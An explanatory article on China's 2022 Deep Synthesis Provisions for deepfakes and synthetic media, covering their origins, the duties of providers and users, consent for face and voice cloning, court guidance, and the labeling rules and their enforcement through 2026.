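# China's 2022 Deep Synthesis Provisions: rules for deepfakes and other synthetic media

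## What are the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and why did China write them?

The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services (the Provisions) are China's rules for online services that use algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Chinese regulators call this "deep synthesis". Its most notorious product is the deepfake, a realistic synthetic image, sound or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The Provisions also cover chatbots, music generators and photo repair. They apply to the companies that run such services, the companies that supply the technology and the people who use it, and they require labels on much of the output.

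The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, adopted the Provisions at an office meeting on 3 November 2022. The industry and public security ministries gave their consent, and the heads of all three bodies issued Order No. 12, dated 25 November. These details come from the official Chinese text, the CAC's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022). The final version became public on 11 December, the date on the CAC's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), an English rendering of its web page. The Provisions took effect on 10 January 2023.

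The Provisions are a departmental rule, the kind that Chinese ministries and agencies make. They rank below laws, which the legislature passes, and administrative regulations, which the State Council (the cabinet) issues. Under Article 2, a law or administrative regulation prevails where it provides otherwise. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), the notice that issued China's later labeling rules, also reflects this ranking, listing the Provisions after the Cybersecurity Law among "laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules". So the Provisions mostly add detail to existing statutes, and Article 1 names three of them: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

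### What counts as deep synthesis, and who has duties

Article 2 applies the Provisions to anyone who uses deep synthesis technology to provide internet information services within China. Article 23 defines that technology as the use of generative and synthetic algorithms, such as deep learning and virtual reality, to make text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other online information. It then gives six kinds, each with examples:

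1. text, such as writing passages, changing the style of a text, or question-and-answer dialogue;
2. speech, such as text-to-speech, voice conversion or editing the attributes of a voice;
3. other sound, such as generating music or editing background noise;
4. biometric features in images and video, such as generating, swapping or manipulating faces, or changing a person's posture;
5. other features of images and video, such as generating, enhancing or restoring a picture;
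6. digital people and virtual scenes, such as three-dimensional reconstruction.

The list is open: the words "including but not limited to" stand in front of it.

AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), a copy of China Law Translate's English translation, mistranslates a key phrase in the definition of deep synthesis. It refers to "generative sequencing algorithms", but the Chinese term, 生成合成类算法, means generative and synthetic algorithms. The word "sequencing" might lead readers to think the rule covers only a narrow technical class of algorithms.

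The first item on the list covers chatbots. Question-and-answer dialogue was already in the draft of January 2022, which DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) prints in Chinese and English. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the final text was signed. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that the Provisions technically covered such tools but that their drafters did not anticipate how powerful or popular the tools would become. Regulators wrote further rules for generative AI within eight months.

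Article 23 also defines three roles: provider, technical supporter and user. For a phone app that puts its customers' faces into film scenes, the provider is the company that runs the app. If that company rents its face-swapping model from another firm, the other firm is the technical supporter. The customer who uploads a selfie and posts the finished clip is the user. An organization or an individual can hold any of these roles, and the definitions don't stop one company from holding two at once, for example by running its own chatbot while supplying the underlying model to others.

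### A face-swap video and a clause in the Civil Code

Face-swapped clips had circulated in China since at least 2018, and the first were made by amateurs experimenting with machine learning, according to *Huanlian, or changing faces* (2021), an article on the history of Chinese deepfakes. They became a national topic after a clip was posted on the video site Bilibili on 25 February 2019. *'Face-changed' images cause stir online* (Zhang, 2019) reported that a user called Huanlian Ge ("Face Change Bro") had replaced the face of the actress Athena Chu in the 1994 television series *The Legend of the Condor Heroes* with that of another star, Yang Mi, without Yang's knowledge. Some viewers thought the result looked totally real, while others asked whether it infringed Yang's rights in her own image. The user replied that he sought no profit and hoped to teach people to recognize fakes, but he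 removed the video and apologized within two days, according to Sheehan.

The legislature was then drafting a Civil Code. On 20 April 2019, only two months after a fan's edit of a costume drama, its Standing Committee took up a revised version of the part on personality rights, which protects such things as a person's likeness and privacy. The revision barred any organization or individual from infringing another's likeness through "digital technology forgery", in the wording of Synced's *China Prohibits ‘Deepfake’ AI Face Swapping Techniques* (2019). *Altering faces via AI deepfake may be outlawed* (Cao, 2019) reported that the revision also dealt with imitated voices. Shen Chunyao, the senior legislator who presented the draft, said that "some authorities" had raised the problem, and that misuse of the technology harmed national security and the public interest as well as likeness rights.

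Lawmakers passed the Civil Code on 28 May 2020, with effect from 1 January 2021, as Xinhua's *China's Civil Code Adopted at National Legislature* records, so the clause bound nobody until 22 months after the viral video. Sheehan's statement that the amendments "were formally adopted in June" of 2019 is wrong. Shen (2019), in *全国人民代表大会宪法和法律委员会关于《民法典各分编（草案）》修改情况和《中华人民共和国民法典（草案）》编纂情况的汇报*, his committee's report to the Standing Committee that December, puts the third reading of the personality rights part in August 2019 and presents the whole Code as a draft that had yet to go before the full legislature. A clause of this sort gives the person in the picture a civil claim, but leaves open what the platform that hosts the tool or the clip has to do.

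### Zao and the rules of 2019

The platform question became urgent at the end of August 2019, when Momo, a company best known for a dating app, released Zao, an app that let anyone paste their own face into a film or television clip. The Taipei Times (2019) reported millions of downloads over the first weekend and traffic so heavy that the servers nearly crashed. People then became alarmed by the user agreement, which gave the app a free, worldwide right to use any image or video that customers created on it, according to Caixin Global's *Face swap app Zao apologizes for user confusion and promises data protection* (2019). The alarm spread so widely that the payment company Alipay had to reassure the public that Zao could not defeat its facial-recognition payments. Zao amended the agreement. On 3 September, the industry ministry summoned Momo's executives and ordered a self-review of the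 app and changes to its data practices, according to TechNode's *Regulator raps Momo over deepfake app Zao's data collection* (2019).

One skilled person made the Yang Mi clip, and its victim was a celebrity. Zao let anyone with a phone use the technique, and the complaint against it was about what a company might do with millions of ordinary people's faces.

In late November 2019 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator, issued rules on online audio and video services. The CAC named deepfakes among its reasons in a press Q&A, *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019). The rules required providers and users to mark "non-authentic" audio and video conspicuously and forbade them to make fake news with the new techniques. Providers also had to deploy detection technology, refute rumors, and assess the security of new functions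 that had media attributes or could mobilize the public. The rules were largely precautionary. TechNode's *China targets deepfake content with new regulation* (2019) quoted Jing Dong, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as saying that China was "not facing any serious problems with deepfakes" but that the technology was getting easier to use and the fakes more sophisticated.

Sheehan thinks the 2019 rules were probably a slapdash answer to the outcry over Zao. He finds the range of applications they covered vague, perhaps on purpose, and the labeling requirement vague too. The rules dealt with audio and video, so a synthetic news article or photograph could fall outside them. They required little more of firms that supplied the technology than obeying the law and national standards. The CAC came close to conceding these weaknesses two years later, in the explanatory note to its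 2022 draft, which DigiChina reproduces in Chinese. The note listed the 2019 rules among the CAC's earlier efforts and said it now needed to clarify and refine the scenarios in which the technology is used, and to issue dedicated rules that were systematic, targeted and workable.

### From a technical committee to a draft

The CAC knew how to police online content but had less in-house knowledge of AI, and it had begun to fill that gap before Zao existed. In early 2019, according to Sheehan, it charged the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which brings together companies, universities and government, with setting up a Cyberspace Technical Committee. A think tank under the industry ministry led the work. The committee's three subjects were deepfakes, recommendation algorithms and the detection of illegal content. In January 2020 it asked companies to describe their software for making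 or detecting deepfakes and to send in recommendations. It also drafted methods for evaluating detectors and built a prototype system for managing fabricated video, about which little is known. Sheehan traces no particular article of the Provisions to the committee, but its work familiarized the CAC with the technology and let the CAC try out ideas on the firms it would later regulate.

The political mandate came in December 2020, when the Communist Party's Central Committee published an outline for building a "rule of law-based society" by 2025. Among many other tasks, the outline called for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan sees their inclusion as a success for the CAC, which had spent the previous years making itself the natural regulator for both.

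The CAC released its draft on 28 January 2022, with an explanatory note that listed the Party's instruction as the first reason for the rules. The second was that people were using deep synthesis to spread illegal information, damage reputations and impersonate others for fraud. The market was also growing quickly. Sixth Tone, citing a Tsinghua University report, said deepfake-related videos had increased tenfold between 2017 and 2021. The CAC said it had visited companies, research institutes and universities, then held seminars with technical and legal experts, whom it did not name. According to Sheehan's reconstruction of the usual procedure, a text goes around the CAC's own bureaus, then to other ministries, then to the public, and then back to the ministries. The draft carried only the CAC's name, and the two ministries joined for the final version ten months later.

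### Who changed "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"?

The Party had asked for rules on deepfakes (深度伪造, literally "deep forgery"), but the CAC's rules use the term "deep synthesis" (深度合成) throughout and never use the older word. Tencent Research Institute, the policy think tank of the company behind the messaging app WeChat, had promoted the new term in a May 2020 report on AI-generated content with "deep synthesis" in its title. As Sheehan summarizes it, the institute called it "amateur and unscientific" to use "deepfake" for all synthetic media, and offered "deep synthesis" as a neutral replacement. The institute described uses in entertainment, education and healthcare. It acknowledged the risks of fraud and misinformation, but urged governments not to rush.

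Tencent, whose film, games and streaming businesses stood to gain from the technology, kept up its campaign. In a white paper, the company said the technique was "not just about 'faking' and 'deceiving'" and asked regulators to "be prudent", according to MIT Technology Review's *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good*. In July, Tencent Research Institute published *“AI深度合成”首次纳入民法典,一文解读趋势、前景与治理* (2020), whose title generously describes a clause about forgery as the entry of "AI deep synthesis" into the Civil Code.

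The timing makes it plausible that Tencent influenced the name. Sheehan found no use of "deep synthesis" in Chinese state media before Tencent's May 2020 report, and some use in the eighteen months between the report and the CAC's draft. But the Central Committee was still writing "deepfake" seven months after the report. The term changed at some point in the next thirteen months, while the CAC was drafting, and we don't know how. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it directly, or officials may have picked it up because it had become current among policy people. The CAC's visits to companies show only that companies had a way to suggest the term.

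Tencent's influence over the scope of the rules is harder to establish. Sheehan suggests that Tencent's report may have backfired by advertising so many uses of the technology that regulators, who had been thinking mainly about face swaps, were encouraged to cover them all. He allows that they may have planned a broad rule anyway, and the wording gives that some support. The official definition pairs "deep learning" with "virtual reality", as did the CAC's account of its November 2019 rules, half a year before Tencent's report. In its note to the draft, the CAC also treats "generative and synthetic algorithms" as something its earlier rules had addressed. Text and still images are the real additions to the 2019 rules, and Tencent's catalogue of applications may have helped bring them in. On this evidence, Tencent probably supplied the name, but a good part of the definition was the CAC's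 own.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The most consequential revision reduced the duties of companies that supply the technology behind deep synthesis services. The January 2022 draft defined a "provider" as any organization that offered such a service or gave technical support to one. A company that only licensed out a voice model would therefore have had all of a provider's duties, including checking the identity of people it never dealt with. The final text treats technical supporters as a separate group. They share providers' duties on training data, consent for edits to faces and voices, security assessment and algorithm registration, but only providers must check identities, review content and label it.

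The CAC also lengthened the list of technologies. For pictures without biometric features, the draft mentioned only editing, such as enhancement and repair. The final text added image generation, along with digital people and digital simulation. Because the general definition already mentioned making images and the list was open-ended from the start, these additions clarified the rule's scope more than they extended it. However, image generation was about to become one of the most common uses of the technology.

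The CAC relaxed the labeling rules in the final text. The draft required a conspicuous label on all output from five types of service and required providers to stop transmitting any of that output that lacked one. The final text keeps the five types but requires the conspicuous label only where the content might confuse or mislead the public, and it drops the duty to stop transmitting unlabeled content.

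## What must services and users do, and whose consent does a face or voice edit need?

In this section's fictional example, an app called Parrot copies voices. A user uploads a minute of someone's speech and types a sentence, and the app produces a clip of that voice reading it. Parrot's provider rents the voice model from a technical supporter, and a user named Li wants to clone his colleague Chen's voice. The duties in the example come from the official Chinese text of the Provisions.

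### What the provider must know about Li and his clip

Article 9 requires providers to verify their users' identities. They can use a mobile number, an identity card number, the state's online identity service or, for organizations, a registration code. Chinese carriers register phone numbers under real names, so a provider can verify a user by sending a code to their phone.

The article requires the provider to verify its users, but its specific ban is narrower than that duty. It forbids offering "information publication services" to unverified users and doesn't mention synthesis itself. If Parrot let an anonymous visitor make a clip and save it to a phone, it would neglect the general duty without breaking the ban. The visitor could then post the clip on another platform, subject only to that platform's own identity check.

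Under the first paragraph of Article 6, nobody, including technical supporters, may use deep synthesis to make or spread information that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, or to engage in prohibited activities such as endangering national security, harming the nation's image, disturbing economic or social order, or infringing other people's rights. The second paragraph forbids providers and users from making or spreading "fake news information".

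The provider must enforce these bans. Article 10 requires it to review users' inputs and the output, by software or by hand. For Parrot that means the voice sample, the typed sentence and the finished clip, so the review starts before Li shares the clip. The provider must also keep logs and maintain a library of features for recognizing "illegal and negative information". When it finds such information, it must deal with it, keep a record, report to the authorities and act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. Such a filter can catch a forbidden phrase, but it can't verify that the voice in the sample belongs to Li.

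If the provider discovers that someone has used Parrot to make or spread false information, Article 11 requires it to refute the rumor promptly and report it. Article 12 requires the provider to set up an accessible channel for appeals from users and complaints from the public, so Chen can complain without an account. The provider must also publish how it handles complaints and appeals and how long it will take, but the article lets it set its own deadline.

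### What the police do about AI rumors

Police can also act against users who post false content. On 24 November 2026, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published ten cases from that year in *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (2026). A user surnamed Ma generated a video of the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie, a tourist site, snapping while visitors fled. Another user depicted a Guangzhou night market flooded almost up to the power lines. Others invented a factory making toxic artificial rice, a norovirus outbreak in four provinces, and a student whose university entrance papers someone had swapped. The bureau attributed eight of the cases to a desire for attention and followers. In the other two, an angry fan forged a performer's posts and a livestream seller used a public figure's likeness.

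Police took criminal measures against three people and imposed administrative penalties in the other seven cases. In Chinese procedure, criminal measures are steps such as detention or bail before any trial. The bureau quoted two statutes. The Public Security Administration Punishments Law allows five to ten days' detention for spreading rumors to disturb public order, with a possible fine of up to 1,000 yuan, and less for minor cases. The Criminal Law allows up to three years in prison for inventing a danger, epidemic, disaster or police alert and seriously disrupting public order, and three to seven years if the consequences are serious.

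The bureau did not cite the Provisions, identify the tools these people had used, or report whether any provider had reviewed the prompts. The cases are good evidence that police punish users for AI rumors, but they provide almost none about whether providers carry out the review that Article 10 requires. The police chose the ten examples themselves, so the examples can't show how common such rumors are.

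### Are these content rules a form of censorship?

One objection to Articles 6 and 10 is that their central terms are vague and encourage censorship. The Provisions do not define "fake news information" or "illegal and negative information", although Article 23 defines "training data" and "immersive realistic scenes".

Sheehan describes an earlier CAC regulation, from late 2019, on the "online information content ecosystem", which encouraged positive content, discouraged "negative" content and banned illegal content. It listed kinds of undesirable content, so providers have some guidance on what "negative" means. But the objection is stronger in another way, because that regulation treated negative content as separate from illegal content, while Article 10 makes providers act on and report both.

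Article 6 also requires anyone who republishes news made with deep synthesis to take it from an outlet that the state recognizes as a source of online news. An accurate report read by a synthetic presenter can't be republished if it came from an outlet without that recognition. Because the rule depends on who published the news, it is poorly suited to preventing falsehoods.

One argument for the rules is that a realistic fake video of a collapsing bridge can cause panic, and many governments would want it taken down. Most of the cases the police have published are of this kind, but some concern food safety, school uniforms and the fairness of exams, subjects on which Chinese citizens also have true complaints. The provider has to tell true from false quickly and then report to the authorities, so it is safer for it to remove too much than too little.

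Sheehan traces the regulation to the party-state's concern with online content. He concludes that China's data and AI rules in general give citizens meaningful protection from companies but not the same protection from the party-state. The duties on Parrot support his point about the party-state. Its provider holds Li's verified identity, his recordings, the words he typed and a log. If he defames Chen, those records help her find him. They would equally help the police find a user who made an official appear to say something satirical, and no article of the Provisions limits how the authorities may use what providers report. Sheehan's point about companies is more doubtful for faces and voices, because the Provisions require rather little of companies there.

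### Training data and security assessments

Article 14 requires both the provider and the technical supporter to keep training data secure and to follow the rules on personal information if the data contains any. Article 15 requires both to review their algorithms periodically. It also requires a security assessment of any model, template or other tool that can generate or edit faces, voices or other biometric information, or objects and scenes that may involve national security or the nation's image.

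A voice-cloning model always meets the first test, so both the company that runs Parrot and the firm that supplies its model need an assessment. Each may do the assessment itself or hire a professional body. The article does not list what the assessment must examine, and it does not require anyone to check whether users clone the voices of people who have not agreed.

### Whose consent?

Under the second paragraph of Article 14, providers and technical supporters that offer a function for editing faces, voices or other biometric information must prompt users to notify the person whose information they want to edit, and to obtain that person's separate consent. Separate consent (单独同意) means consent to this one use, which nobody can bundle into general terms. A clause in Chen's employment contract about "company recordings" would not meet this requirement. AGORA's copy of the English translation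 uses "independent consent", which readers could mistake for consent free from pressure.

Li must therefore get Chen's consent, and the company must remind him to ask for it. If Parrot shows him a notice before he uploads the recording, and he taps "I have permission", the provider has done what this paragraph of the Provisions requires. It need not see Chen's consent, contact her, or compare the sample with Li's own voice. The technical supporter must also prompt Li, but it may have no screen that he would see, in which case it would have to arrange for Parrot to show the prompt.

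The consent rule also has a small gap, because it covers only tools that edit biometric information, while Article 15 covers tools that "generate or edit" it. Leaving out "generate" makes sense for an invented face, since there is nobody to ask. But a supplier of cloned voices might argue that it needs no consent because its model generates new speech and doesn't edit anyone's. The argument is weak, since the clone reworks a real person's voice, but adding "generate" to the rule, which takes two characters in Chinese, would have ruled it out.

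Article 14 requires the provider to prompt users to get consent "in accordance with law", which mainly means the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. Article 28 of that law classes biometric data as sensitive personal information. If a company or person relies on consent to process such data, Article 29 requires the consent to be separate, and Article 30 requires an explanation of why the processing is necessary and how it affects the person whose data is used. However, Article 72 exempts natural persons who handle personal information for personal or family affairs. If Li clones his late grandfather's voice to play at a family dinner, the exemption probably covers him. It probably does not cover a clip of Chen that he posts publicly, and a joke in an office group chat is a less clear case. The company behind Parrot is not a natural person, so it can't use the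 exemption for its own handling of the recording.

The Civil Code has no such general exemption for private use. Article 1019 forbids making, using or publishing a person's likeness without consent, subject to exceptions in law, and Article 1023 extends this protection to voices by analogy. Chen therefore has a claim against Li even where the Personal Information Protection Law does not apply to him. The Provisions leave it to other laws whether she also has a claim against the company, and Chinese courts have had to work out the answer.

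### How the courts filled the gap

The Beijing Internet Court issued the first ruling on an AI-generated voice in April 2024. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) summarizes the ruling as holding that using AI to recreate a person's identifiable voice without consent can infringe that person's rights. The claimant was a voice actor whom a media company had hired to record audiobooks. The media company gave recordings to a software company, which used them to build a text-to-speech product. The media company owned the copyright in the recordings, but the court held that this did not include a right to let others clone her voice. It ordered the two companies to pay her 250,000 yuan. Firms that had only bought or resold the finished voice paid no damages because the court found they were not at fault.

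Those defendants were businesses that had made or traded in a voice, and none was in Li's position. The Supreme People's Court came closer to his case on 7 September 2026, when it issued *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), 24-point guidelines for lower courts on AI disputes. They list eight statutes as their basis, from the Civil Code to the Civil Procedure Law, but not the Provisions.

Point 4, on replicas, treats faces and voices a little differently. A person can win a claim over likeness if someone, without consent, generates a recognizable digital image of them and uses or publishes it. For a voice, it is enough that someone used the person's voice as training material and generated a recognizable imitation of its timbre, intonation and style. Publication isn't required, so on that wording Li infringes Chen's rights once Parrot has produced the clip, even if it never leaves his phone. If he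 then makes the cloned voice say false things that damage her reputation, or a third person's, he is liable for that harm too. Close relatives can sue over unauthorized replicas of the dead.

The provider's liability is narrower because, unless a statute provides otherwise, point 3 makes it depend on fault. Judges are to weigh, among other things, what developers and providers did to prevent infringement and what was technically possible. The Provisions might matter indirectly here, because a provider that never showed the prompt required by Article 14 would struggle to argue that it had taken care.

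Point 7 then adapts the Civil Code's rule for online platforms. The *People's Court Daily*, in *以人为本智能向善* (2026), identifies it as the "notice and deletion" rule of Article 1195, often known as the safe harbor. A user who maliciously induces an AI service to generate infringing content is liable. The provider can also become liable if the victim notifies it and it does not promptly take steps such as stopping the output or blocking the instruction. The notice must contain preliminary evidence and the victim's real identity. Chen would therefore have to learn that the clip exists, find out that Parrot made it and write to the company before this rule could help her.

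The fit with a cloning app is awkward because Li used Parrot for the purpose the company built it for, whereas someone who induces a chatbot to defame a person steers a general tool toward a bad result. A court could decide that a company that turns Chen's recording into a voice is itself the party that point 4 describes, as the software company was in Beijing, and hold it liable without waiting for notice. It could also treat the company as a conduit for Li, since the guidelines don't settle the question.

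The court's adjudication committee, which approved them, discussed curbing the "profit impulse" of developers and providers so that they would take more responsibility for safety, according to the same newspaper's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). The article explains that point 8, on injunctions, was included because victims of cloned faces and voices struggle to prove their case, lack channels for complaint and face high legal costs. The lack of channels is striking, since Article 12 of the Provisions requires providers to maintain one and had by then been in force for more than three and a half years. The article gives no figures, so it is hard to know whether providers had ignored the duty or victims couldn't tell which provider to approach.

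A court can issue an injunction before a full trial. Liu Yan (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, reported an example from Si Yanli, a court official, in which someone has swapped a victim's face into material that spreads a sexual rumor, and delay would cause harm that is hard to repair. If the victim has evidence of this, a court can order the user to stop and order platforms and AI providers to take measures to limit the spread. An early order may help Chen more than damages two years later.

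### The campaign against fake celebrities

The CAC has also acted against unauthorized replicas through the platforms that carry them. It announced on 6 November, in *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026), that platforms under its direction had removed more than 47,000 items and dealt with 3,961 accounts in a campaign against AI impersonation of public figures. It gave partly masked names for 14 accounts on WeChat, Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Kuaishou. Seven had used celebrities' faces or voices, or pictures of their relatives, to sell goods. Four had posed as famous people and told stories in the first person to gain followers. Two had spread rumors, including one that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease, and one had shown celebrities in vulgar dances and intimate scenes. Buyers in the sales cases may have their own remedy, because the September guidelines let courts award them punitive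 damages if the impersonation amounts to fraud, as Liu reported.

These numbers are large but hard to interpret. The CAC did not estimate how many impersonations were online, so 47,000 could be most of them or a small fraction. A higher total next year might mean more fakes or a more thorough search. "Dealt with" can mean anything from a warning to a closed account. The CAC also said it had acted against platforms with serious problems, but it did not name them or the penalties. It did not mention the companies whose tools had made the fakes, so we don't know whether any of those tools had prompted their users to ask for consent. All the victims in the announcement were public figures or their relatives, so it offers no evidence of how someone like Chen would fare.

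## How must synthetic content be labeled?

While the consent rule protects Chen, whose voice Li copied, the labeling rules in Articles 16 to 18 of the Provisions are meant to help everyone who later hears the clip and officials who want to trace it.

Article 16 requires the provider to add a technical mark to everything its users generate or edit, in a way that doesn't interfere with their use of the service. People need not be able to see it. AGORA's copy of the English translation calls these marks "symbols", which hides the link to the next article, since the Chinese text uses the same word (标识) for both. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label on the output of five kinds of service, where they might confuse or mislead the public:

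1. dialogue or writing services that imitate a person in text;
2. services that generate or imitate voices, or significantly change what identifies a speaker;
3. services that generate, swap or manipulate faces, or manipulate posture;
4. services that generate or edit realistic immersive scenes;
5. other services that generate or significantly alter content.

All other services only have to offer a labeling function and tell users they can use it. Article 18 forbids anyone from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal either kind of mark.

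### Where "might cause confusion" leaves doubt

| Output | Technical mark (Article 16) | Conspicuous label (Article 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot reply | Yes | Yes, if readers might take it for a person's writing |
| Cloned voice | Yes | Yes, since listeners could easily mistake it for the speaker |
| Face swap | Yes | Yes if it looks real; an obvious joke is arguable |
| Color-corrected photo | Yes, if a generative or synthetic algorithm did the work | The user's choice, unless the change is significant |

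The Provisions are hard to apply to edited photos. Their definition of deep synthesis includes enhancing and restoring pictures, so it covers an AI color tool but probably not a plain brightness slider. Whether the result needs a visible label depends on the word "significantly", which the Provisions don't define. Warming the colors of a holiday snapshot is surely harmless, but the same tool could turn the gray river below a factory red and start a pollution scare.

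Someone who opens a chatbot knows that a machine is answering, but a stranger who reads the reply on a forum may not, and the provider has to decide on the label before it knows where the text will go. It is also unclear whether the test for misleading content applies to a service as a whole or to each thing it makes. If a face-swapping app puts a user's features on a cartoon carrot, the provider could argue that nobody would be misled and that only the optional labeling function applies, though a cautious company would label the result anyway.

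### The rules that made labeling workable

The Provisions did not specify the wording, size or file format of labels. Platforms made their own rules. In 2023 the short-video app Douyin told creators to "prominently label" AI-generated content, according to *Amid AI Content Boom in China, Douyin Vows Greater Scrutiny*. That August the national committee for cybersecurity standards published a voluntary technical guide to labeling generated content.

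The Labeling Measures, which the CAC and three other agencies issued in March 2025, and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, added binding detail. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. The Measures distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are in the file's data and not easily noticed. Article 4 of the Measures requires explicit labels for services covered by the first paragraph of Article 17 of the Provisions. Article 5 requires the technical mark in Article 16 of the Provisions to take the form of an implicit label.

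Article 4 takes its condition for labeling from Article 17, so it leaves the same doubt about when a service might confuse or mislead the public. An appendix to the standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), lists typical cases and adds text-to-image, text-to-video and music services to those named in the Provisions. But the appendix is only informative (non-binding), and it repeats the same condition.

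The standard is far more exact about the labels themselves. A written or spoken label must include "人工智能" (artificial intelligence) or "AI", together with a word for "generated" or "synthesized", so "AI生成" (AI-generated) is enough. The other requirements depend on the medium:

- **Text:** a written notice, or a small corner mark reading "AI", at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle.
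- **Images:** a written notice at an edge or corner, with characters at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side.
- **Audio:** a spoken notice at normal speed, or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle.
- **Video:** a written notice at an edge or corner of the opening picture, under the same 5% rule, for at least two seconds at normal playing speed.

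For an image of 1080 by 1920 pixels, the label's characters must be at least 54 pixels high, which is 5% of the shortest side. The minimum is the same in portrait and landscape. For a frame of 3840 by 2160 pixels, it is 108 pixels.

The audio rhythm is Morse code for "AI". It is a cheap way to comply, as the CAC notes in its press Q&A on the Labeling Measures, but a listener who doesn't know Morse will hear only beeps. A spoken notice would be much more useful to anyone who receives Li's clip. At the standard's normal speed of roughly 120 to 160 characters a minute, the six characters of "人工智能生成" take two to three seconds to say.

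The Labeling Measures require a notice around the video player as well as a two-second label at the start of the video, which partly helps viewers who join halfway through. Chatbots can show a notice that stays on the screen instead of labeling the text. But if a service lets users download, copy or export its output, the file must contain an explicit label. It is unclear how this applies to a paragraph copied to the clipboard, which isn't a file.

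### The hidden label and the platform's checks

The implicit label goes in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with a picture or recording. The standard prescribes a field called "AIGC" with seven entries. One gives the content's status as 1 if it is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, or 3 if it is suspected to be. Two record the company that made the content and the unique number that company gave it. Two more record the platform that spread the content and the platform's number for it. The last two are reserve fields, where companies may store security information such as a digital signature.

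When Parrot produces the clip of Chen's voice, it writes a 1, its own name and a serial number. Li then posts the clip, and Article 6 of the Labeling Measures obliges the platform to check the metadata. What the platform must show depends on what it finds:

- If the metadata identifies the clip as synthetic, the platform marks it as AI-generated.
- If the metadata is missing but Li declares that he used AI, the platform marks the clip as possibly AI-generated.
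- If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of synthesis, it marks the clip as suspected AI-generated.

In each case the platform adds its own name and number to the file. Investigators can then trace the clip to Parrot, which knows who Li is because it had to verify his identity.

Platforms must read metadata, but their duty to detect synthetic content is less strict. Article 6 specifies what they must do once they have found traces of synthesis, but not how hard they must look or how accurate their detection must be, so a platform with a poor detector has less to label.

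Under Article 9, providers may also supply output without an explicit label if the user asks for it, the user agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labeling, and the provider keeps logs, including who received the output, for at least six months. The exception covers only the explicit label, so the implicit one stays. In its Q&A, the CAC justifies the exception by industry's needs and adds that the user must declare and label the content before publishing it. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a newsletter article written almost ten months after the Measures took effect, found some companies selling watermark-free output as a premium tier and others whose overseas services add no watermark by default. Article 9 doesn't forbid charging, but a paid tier gives the company a reason to make the visible label annoying.

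### Who has been punished for missing labels?

On 12 February 2026, the CAC announced a campaign against false AI-generated content that carried no label. Platforms had acted against 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called the campaign the first major enforcement action regulators had disclosed since labels became mandatory.

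Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, summarizes the CAC's examples. Some accounts posted content showing a dog rescuing a baby at a high-speed rail station and another dog defusing a bomb. Others cloned athletes and actors, sometimes to sell New Year greetings in their voices, or faked fires. Some made gory videos of children's cartoon characters. Others shared or sold tools and lessons for removing AI labels, some through shops on Taobao and other marketplaces. Article 18 of the Provisions bans removing the labels, and the Labeling Measures extend the ban to anyone who supplies tools or services for malicious removal.

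Apart from the removal tools, nearly all these examples involved content that was false or offensive as well as unlabeled. They show that a missing label makes things worse for someone who posts a fake fire, but they give little evidence of what happens to someone who posts a harmless AI-generated image, such as a sunset, without a label.

In April the CAC acted against companies that make the tools. Reuters reported that it had ordered three services owned by ByteDance, Douyin's parent company, to comply with the labeling rules: the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reported that the services had violated the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures as well as the Labeling Measures. The sanctions listed in Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated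 content labeling violations* (2026) were mild: regulatory inquiries, correction orders and warnings, plus unspecified penalties for the individuals responsible. Neither the Provisions nor the Labeling Measures sets a scale of fines for missing labels. Both refer to the penalties in other laws, and Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reported that experts wanted clearer penalties.

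The CAC next targeted short video. Between January and May 2026 it took down more than 520,000 fake, misleading or hard-to-verify short videos and penalized over 68,000 accounts, according to Yicai Global (2026). These figures may overlap with February's, so the two sets can't simply be added together. In May the regulator required short videos to be labeled before publication and told platforms to label old ones, MLex (2026) reported. AI-generated material is one of the six compulsory label categories. In September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported 5.61 million removals, but that campaign also covered violent and vulgar content and harm to minors, so the total is a poor measure of labeling enforcement.

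### Do the labels appear, and do they help?

Providers label content on a huge scale. In their first four months under the rules, the main generation services labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and leading social media platforms put notices on more than 220 million, according to Xinhua's February article. The first number is almost 700 times the second, but that is not necessarily alarming, because most chatbot replies are never shared outside the chat. Neither number comes with a total for comparison, so nobody can use them to work out what share of the synthetic clips on Douyin carries a label.

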